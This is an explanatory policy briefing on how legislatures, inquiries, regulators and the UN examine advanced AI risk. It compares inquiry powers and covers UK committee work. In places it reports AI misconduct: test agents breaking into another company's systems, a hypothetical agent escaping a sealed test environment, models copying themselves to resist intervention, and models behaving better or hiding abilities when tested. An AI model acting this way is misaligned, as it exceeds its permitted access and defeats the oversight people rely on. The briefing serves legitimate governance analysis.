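# Parliamentary Inquiries and International Cooperation on Advanced AI Risk

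## What is being called for, and why

Since 2023, legislators, scientists, campaigners and the UN Secretary-General have asked governments to find out how dangerous advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is and to agree on rules for it, doing at least some of this work jointly. They have called for parliaments to question witnesses, scientists to review the research, and specialists to test AI products and reconstruct accidents. Interest among states has grown fast. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements at the UN General Assembly's general debate in September 2026, up from five four years earlier.

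Some of these calls are for an investigation or a standing body of experts, while more than 70,000 people have signed a call for a prohibition.

### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the agents built on them. An agent is a computer system that plans and acts towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser, with little or no human oversight. The frontier moves quickly, so a law that listed frontier models by name would go out of date within a year or two. On GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science questions, the best models scored 36% in 2023 and around 95% in 2026, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel, 2026), a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly.

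Superintelligence is hypothetical AI that would outperform humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a UK House of Commons Library briefing, reports a continuing debate over whether superintelligence is possible and, if so, whether anyone could control it.

Most of the calls concern two kinds of risk. One is misuse, which is harm that a person intends and AI makes easier. Rough gives the example of a malicious user who gets a model's help in developing a biological weapon, such as an engineered virus. Commercial models usually have filters to block such requests, but these sometimes fail. If a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), other people can retrain it for malicious purposes, and the UN Panel judges that the developer can then do almost nothing about it.

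Loss of control means that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the company Hugging Face. People stopped the break-in, but the UN Panel treats it as a warning of how loss of control could happen. Responsibility for harm from loss of control is disputed because no one may have intended it, whereas misuse involves a culprit who can be deterred or arrested.

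### Four tasks that the calls run together

A demand that governments "look into" AI risk can mean any of four jobs, and different people would do each of them.

| Task | Who would do it | What it would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiring | Legislators on a select committee (a standing group that takes evidence and reports to its parliament), or a statutory inquiry that a government sets up with legal power to compel witnesses | Testimony and documents from companies and officials, and a report with recommendations |
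| Assessing | Scientists on an expert panel | A review of existing research: what is known, disputed and unknown |
| Testing and investigating | Technical specialists in a government institute or an independent evaluation group | Results for a particular model, or an account of how a particular incident happened |
| Agreeing rules | Governments, negotiating with one another | Commitments, from voluntary frameworks up to a convention (a binding treaty open to many states) |

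The most recent of the large calls combines assessment, testing, investigation and rules in one proposal. On 23 November 2026 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, closed a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, by asking states to start talks on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". According to allAfrica (2026), its proposed contents included shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that he wanted the framework within a year, along with a shared understanding of emerging risks and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Three days earlier, his technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had told reporters that the framework was "not a treaty, it's not regulation", as quoted in Global Issues' *Bridgetown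 AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Gill described it as something countries could use to build up their own safety arrangements.

Keeping the tasks apart matters because a body equipped for one often cannot do another. The UN Panel's mandate is to be policy-relevant but non-prescriptive, so it could review the evidence on whether anyone knows how to control a superintelligent system, but it could not advise states to ban one. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models before and after release, but only on a voluntary basis, as Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, complains in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. A committee of legislators can question a chief executive on the record, but it will still need someone else to tell it whether the answers are technically sound.

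### Who holds the information

All four tasks are harder because the companies that build frontier models know far more about those models than any government does. In its July 2026 report, the UN Panel found that developers largely design the methods for evaluating their own models' safety. Some laws require disclosures, but government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. The companies also set their own thresholds for when a model is too risky to deploy, and no outsider verifies these thresholds in a standard way. The Panel compared this with medicines and aircraft, for which independent assessment is routine. It concluded that without such assessment, assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill.

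Disclosure would fix only part of this, because the developers do not know everything either. A model that has memorised the answers to a public test will look more capable than it is. A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it would in use, or hide what it can do. Methods for testing agents, which may work unsupervised for long periods, are still immature. An inquiry with legal powers can make a company disclose what it has withheld, but governments also need research and better tests to find out what nobody yet knows.

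Then there is geography. The UN Panel reports that institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025 and institutions in China 35. The rest of the world produced 13. Private companies accounted for 91% of the total. Computing power, which developers need in enormous quantities to train a frontier model, has a similar distribution:

| Location | Share of computing power in the 500 largest known AI supercomputers, 2025 |
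|---|---|
| United States | 75% |
| China | 15% |
| Rest of the world | 10% |

These shares agree with Epoch AI's public dataset, *AI Supercomputers*, which dates them to May 2025, so they are about a year and a half old. They also leave out machines that their owners have kept secret. Neither limitation seems likely to change the overall picture. The gap between companies and governments was widening when Epoch AI took its count, with private computing power growing 2.7-fold a year and public computing power 1.8-fold. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind the dataset, puts the cost of xAI's Colossus, the leading machine in March 2025, at $7 billion for hardware alone. The largest known public machine, El Capitan in California, had less than a quarter of Colossus's performance. A government that wanted to study frontier models by building its own would start far behind the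 leading companies.

The United States and China at least have legal authority over the main developers, but they disagree about what should happen internationally. At a Security Council meeting on frontier AI in September 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", while China took the opposite position, according to the Center on International Cooperation. They have still reached a narrow deal on AI incidents.

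Everyone else depends on foreign companies. The UN Panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model. Gill pointed to a similar gap in the ability to respond when something goes wrong. High-income countries have 500 incident response teams in total and low-income countries have six, according to World Bank figures reported by Global Issues. A country the size of Barbados has little leverage over a developer beyond the conditions it sets on a sale. At Bridgetown, an interviewer asked its prime minister, Mia Mottley, whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a frontier model in an emergency. She said yes, and that this should be a condition of the sale.

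There is a case for pooling information even among countries that can test models themselves. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI observed in the summary of its September 2026 brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern.

### The experts' paper and the superintelligence statement

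Two general calls came before the current round of UN activity, and many later ones draw on the same ideas and people. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) is the more detailed. It circulated in draft in October 2023, and *Science* published it on 20 May 2024, the day before a government summit in Seoul. Its 25 authors included leading researchers from the United States, China and Europe. They accepted that nobody knows how AI will develop, but thought that systems better than humans across many critical fields could arrive within that decade or the next. Their worst case was an irreversible loss of control, in which an AI system might, for example, copy itself across servers around the world, as computer worms do, to stop people from intervening.

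They called first for national institutions with technical expertise and the authority to act quickly. They thought almost every plan at the time underfunded these institutions. The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* compares the US AI Safety Institute's annual budget at the time, $10 million, with the US Food and Drug Administration's $6.7 billion.

They also wanted governments to know what happens inside the companies. Regulators should require incident reports, protect whistleblowers and monitor the use of supercomputers. Outside auditors should have access to a model's internal workings from the start of development. They asked for this much because a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot reliably show that the ability is absent, since the model may display it in a slightly different setting or after further training. Bengio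 and colleagues therefore put the burden of proof on developers, as aviation already does. Developers would have to submit a "safety case", a structured argument, with evidence, that their plans keep risk within acceptable limits.

To address disagreement about the speed of progress, the paper proposes rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain levels of capability. If progress is slow, the strict requirements never apply. This is probably the paper's most useful political idea, because people with very different forecasts could agree to the same rule. It does assume that someone can measure capabilities well enough to know when a model has reached a threshold. The paper also says little about how countries would cooperate, beyond asking that national institutions be able to support international agreements. Two years after publication, the UN Panel found that governments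 mostly see what developers choose to share, which suggests that the paper's request for government insight into AI development remains largely unmet.

The second call is much shorter and goes further. The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, released its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific agreement that the work will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in". Its page at one point listed 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of which came from a parallel petition. The first signatories were an unusual political mix that included Steve Bannon, former Obama national security adviser Susan Rice and five Nobel laureates.

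Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed both documents, denied that it was a ban "in the usual sense" and called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures. That fairly describes the first condition. The second is different because the public could refuse to consent to a system that scientists considered safe.

The institute's evidence on public opinion is its own US poll. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that 64% of respondents thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, and that 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". If he got that figure by subtracting the 5% from 100%, he overstated the poll's findings, because a person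 can dislike the absence of regulation without having a view on superintelligence.

The statement's brevity helped it attract signatures but left important details unresolved. It does not specify who would judge whether scientists agree, how public support would be measured, or who would enforce the prohibition. The definition of superintelligence also varies. On the statement's own page, superintelligence would significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but in Hardin's release it need only do so on "most". A system might meet the looser definition years before the stricter one, so treaty negotiators would have to choose between them.

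Yoshua Bengio was the paper's first author, signed the statement and is one of the UN Panel's two chairs, so the three are not independent of one another. This overlap does not make any of them wrong, and the Panel's 40 members come from every region, but it matters when counting endorsements.

### The sceptics

Sceptics object that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from harms AI is already causing. The UN Panel's list of those harms includes AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and deaths after conversations with chatbots that reinforced users' false beliefs. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues that researchers and policymakers have limited resources and should focus mostly on such urgent problems, leaving superintelligence for later. This argument relied partly on a forecast that progress was slowing, which has not held up. On FrontierMath, a test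 of advanced mathematics, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The point about limited resources does not depend on that forecast.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, make a version of the objection that doesn't depend on a forecast. They argue that the phrase "loss of control" makes a company's failure to secure and supervise its product sound like a technical mystery, and that liability for corporate misbehaviour is reason enough to act without relying on contested claims about catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues had already rejected the choice between present and future harms because the two often share causes and remedies, and also wanted developers to be legally accountable. The two camps are closer on liability than their language suggests, but they disagree about whether it would be enough.

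### Chronology

- November 2023: AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park
- 20 May 2024: *Science* publishes the paper by 25 experts
- 21–22 May 2024: AI Seoul Summit
- February 2025: AI Action Summit, Paris
- 26 August 2025: General Assembly resolution establishing the UN Panel
- 22 October 2025: Statement on Superintelligence
- February 2026: AI Impact Summit, New Delhi
- 1 July 2026: UN Panel's preliminary report
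- 6–7 July 2026: first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva
- July 2026: OpenAI–Hugging Face incident
- 21 September 2026: UN Panel's first thematic brief
- 23 September 2026: Security Council meeting on frontier AI risk
- 23 November 2026: Special Summit on AI Safety, Bridgetown
- End of December 2026 (scheduled): António Guterres leaves office

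## Forms of governmental inquiry and their powers

A government or parliament has five main ways to find out what an AI company knows. A select committee of legislators can question witnesses. A minister can set up a statutory inquiry. Australia and New Zealand also use royal commissions, their most prestigious kind of inquiry. A legislature can pass a law creating an independent commission, as the US Congress did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A regulator can open an investigation under its existing powers.

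The table shows the same stages for each form, using one body or law as the example. Numbers in brackets refer to the House of Commons' *Standing Orders* (SO); the UK Parliament's *Inquiries Act 2005*; Australia's *Royal Commissions Act 1902*, as compiled by the Office of Parliamentary Counsel in March 2026; the New Zealand Parliament's *Inquiries Act 2013*; the US Congress's *Public Law 107-306*, which created the 9/11 Commission; and the US Federal Trade Commission Act.

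| Stage | Select committee (House of Commons) | Statutory inquiry (UK) | Royal commission (Australia; New Zealand) | Independent commission (9/11 Commission) | Regulator (US Federal Trade Commission) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The committee | A minister (s.1) | The Governor-General, on ministers' advice (Aus. s.1A; NZ s.6) | Congress, by statute (s.601) | The regulator |
| Who writes the terms | The committee, within its department's field (SO 152) | The minister, after consulting the chair (s.5) | The government (Aus. s.1A; NZ s.7) | Congress (ss.602, 604) | The commissioners, by resolution (s.20) |
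| Who sits on it | Backbench MPs | A chair, alone or with a panel (s.3) | People the government chooses (Aus. s.1A; NZ s.7) | Ten members from outside government, at most five from one party (s.603) | Its own staff |
| How it gets people and papers | Summons (SO 152), with no working penalty | Notice (s.21); prison or fine (s.35); High Court (s.36) | Aus.: summons or notice (s.2), two years' prison (s.3). NZ: ss.20, 23; fine up to NZ$10,000 (s.30) | Subpoena, enforced by federal courts (s.605) | Civil investigative demand, enforced by federal courts (s.20) |
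| Secret or commercial evidence | Private hearings | Restrictions by minister or chair (s.19) | Orders against publication (Aus. s.6D; NZ s.15) | Security clearances (s.609) | Confidential by default (s.21) |
| What it publishes | Report and most evidence | Full report, with limited exceptions (s.25) | Aus.: no rule in the Act. NZ: minister presents the report to parliament (s.12) | Public versions of its reports (s.606) | Often nothing unless it sues or settles |
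| Must the government respond? | Yes, by convention, within two months | No | No | No | Not applicable; the regulator can act itself |

### Select committees

A Commons committee can open an inquiry without a minister's permission, so it can move quickly. Standing Order No. 152 assigns each departmental committee to examine the spending, administration and policy of one government department. It also gives the committee power to "send for persons, papers and records", a phrase the UK Parliament has used in its orders for decades. The 2026 Commons inquiry into AI risk relies on these powers.

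House of Commons committees' powers over witnesses are weaker than they sound. According to the Institute for Government, a committee normally begins with an informal request, and most witnesses accept. If one refuses, the embarrassment of a formal summons is usually enough to make them attend, as it was for Rupert and James Murdoch over phone hacking. Committees have very few other ways to enforce a summons, and they cannot compel ministers at all. The Commons last fined someone in 1666 and last imprisoned someone in 1880. Kennon, a former Clerk of Committees in the Commons, argues in *The DCMS Committee, Facebook and parliamentary powers and privilege* (2018) that only legislation could revive those penalties.

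In 2018, Dominic Cummings, who had directed the Vote Leave campaign, refused to give evidence on disinformation even after the House of Commons itself ordered him to attend, the first such order in nearly a century. The House formally admonished him in April 2019. Less than four months later, as the Hansard Society's *Will they come when you do call for them* recounts, he became the Prime Minister's chief political adviser. According to a UK Parliament transcript, the chair of a later inquiry into the House's powers over witnesses said that lawyers for rich witnesses were telling their clients, "The Commons has no powers. It cannot force you to attend".

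In 2022 the Committee of Privileges proposed making it a crime to ignore a valid summons without a reasonable excuse. Jones and Ludlam write in *Corporate witnesses and the risks of refusal* that neither the Conservative government of the time nor its Labour successor took this up. They note that the parliaments of Australia, New Zealand and Ireland do have enforcement powers, and that the US Congress routinely subpoenas private citizens.

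A select committee has two advantages. It can release a company document that a newspaper might hesitate to print, because courts will not question what it publishes as evidence. It is also the only one of the five forms whose reports the government routinely answers.

### Statutory inquiries

Under the British Act, a minister may start an inquiry when "particular events" have caused or could cause public concern. The minister appoints the chair and can amend the terms of reference. The panel's powers apply only within those terms, so if a minister asked only how one AI incident happened, the panel might be unable to demand documents about the company's other models. A minister can also end an inquiry early, giving reasons, and the chair then no longer has to deliver a report.

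The chair can order anyone to give evidence or hand over documents, but rarely has to. According to the official notes to the *Inquiries Act 2005*, most witnesses are expected to comply with an informal request. Refusing a formal notice without a reasonable excuse is a crime, and the Act as passed set a maximum sentence of 51 weeks in prison in England and Wales. The chair can also go to the High Court. In the inquiry into the Manchester Arena bombing, a friend of the bomber ignored several requests. Jones and Ludlam report that the chair obtained a court order, and police then arrested the man at Manchester airport and took him to the hearing.

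Witnesses have the same protections as in a civil court, so a company need not disclose its lawyers' advice. The minister or the chair can withhold evidence from the public, for instance to protect national security or commercially sensitive information, but the panel still receives it. The inquiry cannot rule on anyone's civil or criminal liability, although its findings may make liability obvious.

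### Royal commissions

Australia's law gives its commissions the strongest powers of the five forms. A witness cannot refuse to answer on the grounds of self-incrimination unless a prosecution or penalty case on that point is already under way. Courts cannot use the testimony against that witness, except in cases about offences against the Act itself. A commissioner can inspect a document to decide whether legal privilege covers it. A commission that the government has designated for the purpose can ask a judge for a search warrant when its members fear that someone will hide or destroy evidence. Lying to a commission carries up to five years in prison.

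Nothing in the Act compels a witness to reveal "any secret process of manufacture". An AI developer might argue that its training methods are such a process, though it would be harder to argue that an email discussing a safety problem is one.

New Zealand's commissions have milder powers. They can demand documents and summon witnesses, but the maximum fine of NZ$10,000 would do little to deter a frontier developer. Contempt proceedings in the High Court are a more serious threat. The McGuinness Institute (2020) identified 131 royal commissions in New Zealand's history. One purpose it lists for them is to take a sensitive or moral issue out of party politics and build a consensus on it.

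### Commissions created by a legislature

When a minister writes the terms of reference, the government can steer an inquiry away from its own mistakes. Congress avoided this with the 9/11 Commission by writing the terms into law. Party leaders in Congress chose nine of the ten members and the president chose the chair. A subpoena required either the agreement of the chair and vice chair or the votes of six members, so neither party could issue one alone. If a witness disobeyed, a federal court could order compliance and punish further refusal as contempt.

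The law also required federal agencies to supply information and to provide security clearances quickly. Similar requirements would be useful for an AI inquiry, since some evidence on dangerous capabilities is likely to be classified. The drawback is that a legislature must first pass such a law.

### Investigations by regulators

A regulator already has its staff and powers, so it can begin an inquiry without new legislation or a ministerial decision. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and in 2026 it subpoenaed AI developers. Its main tool is the civil investigative demand, which requires a company to produce documents, written answers or testimony. The company can ask the FTC to withdraw the demand. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC has to go to court to enforce the demand.

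A regulator's investigation has to relate to a law it enforces. An FTC lawyer investigating an AI agent's behaviour would ask whether the company had misled its customers or treated them unfairly. The FTC can also order companies to file reports for a general study under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, without suspecting any of them of wrongdoing. This power may be more useful for learning about an industry.

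### A worked example: what did the developer know?

Suppose an AI agent being tested on computers meant to be sealed off gets out and breaks into another company's systems. Accident investigators should work out the technical cause. A separate question is whether the developer knew before the test that the agent could get out. The answer would probably be in logs of earlier tests, internal risk assessments, engineers' messages, and the record of who approved the test.

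A select committee could put the question to the chief executive in public and ask for the company's records, but the company could decline to provide them. A witness who attends may still not answer. When a representative of the fashion retailer Shein appeared before MPs in January 2025, the chair complained of a "reluctance to answer basic questions". The committee's best chance of getting the records might be to ask someone else who has them. In November 2018, MPs investigating disinformation obtained internal Facebook documents from the head of Six4Three, an American company that was suing Facebook. A former employee of the AI developer, or the company that the developer's agent broke into, could be a similar source.

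A British statutory inquiry could demand all of the records except legally privileged ones. It can also order the production of a "thing" for "inspection, examination or testing", which seems broad enough to cover the test environment and perhaps the model itself. The Act lets it appoint expert assessors. But it would still depend on the company to search its files properly. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, which investigated a computer system whose faults led to wrongful convictions of people who ran local branches, had to postpone an important session because of what its *Sir Wyn Williams issues Directions ordering Post Office to rectify failures* calls serious failings in disclosure. From July 2023 every request to the Post Office came with the threat of criminal sanctions, according to the New Law Journal's *All future Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry requests to carry section 21* (2023).

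An Australian royal commission can compel AI engineers to testify, even if their answers might incriminate them. With a warrant, it can have police seize records before anyone deletes them. A New Zealand commission can demand the same documents but has weaker powers to enforce the demand.

An American commission on the 9/11 model could subpoena the records and would have jurisdiction over more of the relevant companies. The FTC could also obtain the records, but the public might never learn what they contained. So every form of inquiry except the Commons committee can realistically compel a company based in its own country to hand over the records.

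### When the company is abroad

For most countries the developer is foreign, and an inquiry may not be able to compel it to give evidence. In 2011 the chief executive of Kraft Foods, Irene Rosenfeld, declined to explain to MPs why Kraft had broken promises it made when buying Cadbury. Kennon points out that nobody could have served an order on her outside the UK. When Mark Zuckerberg repeatedly refused to appear in 2018, the committee's chair could only threaten to summon him the next time he entered the country, as The Independent reported in *UK parliament will issue Mark Zuckerberg with formal summons*.

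Statutory inquiries have the same problem. After a fire killed 72 people in Grenfell Tower, a London block, four employees of Arconic, which made the tower's cladding, refused to testify to the public inquiry. According to the BBC's *Grenfell Tower inquiry*, they said that testifying might breach a French law against giving evidence to foreign proceedings. Inside Housing's *Grenfell cladding company witnesses refuse to attend inquiry* reported that the French authorities had told the company the law was no obstacle. One of the four then changed his mind, but a Grenfell Tower Inquiry transcript records that the other three still refused. Australia's Act allows a commission to take evidence in another country, but only by arrangement with that country and subject to its laws.

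Documents can sometimes make up for a missing witness. Jane MacLeod, the Post Office's former general counsel, lives in Australia and refused to testify to the Horizon inquiry in 2024. The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, found that he had no adequate means of compelling her but could establish her role from her written statement and the papers he already had (*Chair's statement regarding former Post Office General Counsel, Jane MacLeod*). That worked because the Post Office is British and had to hand the papers over. If a foreign AI developer refused to cooperate, an inquiry could get neither testimony nor documents from it. A local subsidiary might not help much, since the British Act covers only documents that a person possesses or has a right to possess.

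A regulator may do better because it can threaten the company's business. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model for documents or for access to the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Few markets are large enough for that threat to work. A smaller country would probably have to insist on access before buying the product, much as Mottley proposed for her kill switch.

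### Inquiries into harm that has not happened yet

Most public inquiries examine why something went wrong, but many of the feared harms from advanced AI have not happened. The British Act refers to "particular events", so it is an awkward basis for studying a future risk. New Zealand's Act covers "any matter of public importance", and Australia's covers any public purpose. A British minister could still open an inquiry into a real AI incident and ask the panel to recommend ways to prevent worse ones. Congress similarly asked the 9/11 Commission how to prevent further terrorism. Governments have also set up inquiries into new technologies without waiting for a disaster.

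The first "test-tube baby", Louise Brown, was born in England in 1978. In July 1982 the British government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider "recent and potential developments" in human fertilisation and embryology. The committee had no legal power to compel anyone. In July 1984 it recommended a statutory authority to license fertility treatment and embryo research, and a ban on keeping an embryo alive in the laboratory beyond 14 days after fertilisation. Three members opposed embryo research altogether. In 1985 Parliament banned commercial surrogacy agencies, which the committee had also opposed. It enacted the licensing system and the 14-day limit in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990.

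The New Zealand government appointed the Royal Commission on Genetic Modification in May 2000, and it reported in July 2001. Its four members were a retired chief justice, a doctor, a scientist and a bishop. It could summon witnesses under the *Commissions of Inquiry Act 1908*, but it mainly gathered views, including more than 10,000 public submissions. It advised the country to keep its options open and proceed carefully. It also proposed a new category of approval that would let regulators attach conditions to the release of a modified organism. In 2002 Parliament imposed a temporary ban on most releases, which the commission had not recommended. A 2003 law then created the conditional approvals, and the ban expired that October.

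Both show that an inquiry can work out rules for a technology before it causes a disaster, but they had an easier task than an AI inquiry would. Scientists in both fields published much of their work, so neither body had to extract the essential facts from a few secretive companies. Warnock's 14-day limit was also easy to apply, whereas measuring whether a model has crossed a dangerous capability threshold is an unsolved technical problem. An AI inquiry would need a remit as broad as theirs, plus the power to demand documents, which Warnock managed without.

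### The objection that inquiries cause delay

Critics worry that an inquiry gives a government a respectable reason to do nothing until the inquiry reports. Some inquiries have been slow. The one into Bloody Sunday, when British soldiers shot civilians in Northern Ireland in 1972, took 12 years and cost £192 million, according to Local Government Lawyer. The Horizon inquiry began in September 2020 and published its first volume in July 2025, according to a ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 8th July 2025* (2025). Test scores since 2023 suggest that frontier AI could change radically over a similar period.

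Giving an inquiry legal powers can delay its report. The Horizon inquiry started without them, and when the government made it statutory, Williams (2021) warned in *Statement from the Chair, 19 May 2021* that this would "inevitably" delay his report. A report may also change little. The McGuinness Institute (2024) quotes an old British verdict that there is probably not much to be said for public inquiries, judged by the reforms they produce. New Zealand's Law Commission is more positive, and credits such inquiries with some of the country's most significant policy changes, including its accident compensation scheme.

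Supporters reply that a government does not have to wait for the final report before acting. The British and American laws both allow interim reports. The New Zealand Gazette's *Royal Commission Inquiry Terms* (2011) required the royal commission on the Canterbury earthquakes to make "both interim and final recommendations" on preventing building failures. Parliament can also legislate while an inquiry sits. In May 2024, more than a year before Williams published his first volume, the British Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds of Horizon convictions. While New Zealand's commission on genetic modification was sitting, a voluntary moratorium held back most field trials and all releases.

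The law allows these measures, but they depend on a government that wants to act. Britain received Warnock's recommendations in 1984 and took six more years to pass the main law, so most of the delay came after the inquiry. Researchers filled the gap with a voluntary licensing body from 1985. Many of the people calling for an AI inquiry already consider voluntary arrangements for AI inadequate. A deadline would at least limit the time lost to the inquiry itself. Congress gave the 9/11 Commission 18 months and later passed a law to extend its life, according to the 9/11 Commission's *About the Commission* page. The Commission still published its final report in July 2004, about 20 months after the president signed the law creating it.

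## The British Parliament's inquiries into AI risk

Britain has so far examined AI risk mainly through select committees, two of which reported in the autumn of 2026. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) on 14 September. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (the Business Committee), made up of MPs, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on 18 November. Both committees want new legislation. The government had promised some in the King's Speech of July 2024, saying it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models. More than two years later, there was still no bill (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*).

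### Pressure from MPs and peers

More than 100 parliamentarians have backed a statement by ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. The statement warns that superintelligent AI would threaten national and global security and asks ministers to introduce the binding rules they promised. It does not call for a ban, so a politician can sign it without accepting everything ControlAI wants.

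Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, went further with a bill to ban superintelligence. In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter supporting it. A backbencher's bill rarely becomes law unless the government gives it parliamentary time, so for now the bill is mostly a way to make ministers state a position. Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which recommended a related ban that September. The two proposals are therefore not fully independent, although Lord Alton of Liverpool, a crossbench peer, chaired the meeting at which the committee agreed its report.

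Peers returned to the subject several times in the first half of the year. On 8 January, one speaker complained that companies had to prepare for unknown and possibly heavy-handed measures, and said this was no way to encourage growth (Parallel Parliament, 2026). On 4 June, another peer told the Lords that the Pope, the head of MI5, military chiefs and Anthropic's founders were asking for action, and contrasted the government's willingness to legislate on cyber security with its hesitation over AI safety (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Both speakers complained of indecision, though the first was more worried about growth and the second about safety.

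### The government's case for existing regulators

Ministers replied that Britain already regulates AI. In April 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament in a written answer that regulation at the point of use was right for the "vast majority" of AI systems (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). This means the law applies when an organisation uses AI for a purpose such as choosing job applicants, and the regulator for that field enforces it. The company that built the underlying model faces few rules written specifically for AI.

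Narayan had made the case at more length on 25 February, in evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026, uncorrected transcript). He compared AI to the internet and to statistical methods, and rejected a comparison with medicines, which need approval before sale. An employer who discriminates breaks equality law whether they use an advanced model or a simple formula, and data protection law works the same way.

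He also thought that the state regulates specific harms better than it regulates a technology, and gave chatbots as an example. Ministers had found that some chatbots might fall outside the Online Safety Act, which makes platforms deal with illegal and harmful content, so they sought powers in another bill to cover them. He relied on AISI for frontier models. He said that no other body in the world had comparable access to models before release, and that he had seen no reason to change its design by establishing it in statute.

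Baroness Chakrabarti asked which regulators could block an AI system before anyone used it. Narayan could name only one clear example, the conditions that a 2025 data law sets for automated decisions. He said that in most other areas, regulators check compliance after release. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee and attended as a guest, asked about a review of gaps in AI regulation that her committee's predecessor had requested in 2023. Narayan said he had not seen a single analysis of that kind. He could describe what his own department had done but could not say whether regulators elsewhere had looked for gaps.

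The point-of-use approach makes sense for a recruitment tool or a benefits system, because someone has chosen to use it, someone else may be harmed, and a regulator knows the field. It is much less useful when a model causes harm inside the company that is building it. No employer or hospital had put OpenAI's agents to use when they broke into Hugging Face, so it is hard to say which sector regulator would have been responsible for preventing something similar in Britain. The phrase "vast majority" leaves room for an exception for frontier models, and the 2024 promise was for such an exception, but ministers have never set out what it would contain.

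By September Narayan was attending Cabinet under a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, and his language had become more open. In a letter published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah had asked him whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the Hugging Face break-in. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Business Committee, had also written to him. Narayan (2026) told Byrne that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He also denied having written to Cabinet colleagues about AI regulation the week before, and enclosed an article he had published in *The Times*.

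### The Joint Committee on Human Rights

In July 2025, the Joint Committee began examining whether existing law protects people's rights when organisations use AI. After receiving more than 70 written submissions and holding ten sessions of oral evidence, it concluded that the law does not. It described profiling of prisoners that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people, software that flagged workers for discipline without good reason, and sexualised deepfakes of women and girls. People often do not know that AI was involved in a decision about them, which makes it difficult to complain.

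One of its main objections is that large developers can pass legal liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, which usually have less money and are less able to find a fault. This directly challenges regulation at the point of use, because it suggests that legal liability often falls on the party least able to prevent the harm.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights heard its evidence on superintelligence on 17 December 2025 from two American academics with different views: Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the Wharton business school. Both said that big technology companies could not be trusted to regulate themselves, according to another uncorrected transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025).

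Yampolskiy thought the companies' motives hardly mattered, because none of them had published a paper, a patent or even a rigorous blog post explaining how to control a superintelligent system. Citing prediction markets, he expected AI with roughly human-level abilities between 2027 and 2030 and put the probability at about 90%. He thought superintelligence would very likely follow soon after. When Sir Desmond Swayne asked how concerned he was on a scale of one to ten, Yampolskiy said 11. He asked the committee to recommend that the government declare uncontrolled superintelligence a national security threat, ban its development in Britain, and then seek similar bans abroad.

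Swayne's colleague Lord Murray asked how anyone could stop superintelligence from being built. Yampolskiy suggested looking at training data. A system for a biological problem might need only DNA data, while a general superintelligence would need nearly all the data available. This would give inspectors something concrete to check, but ordinary chatbots also learn from very broad data, so the test would flag many products that few people want to ban. Yampolskiy said that checking training data would at best delay the problem.

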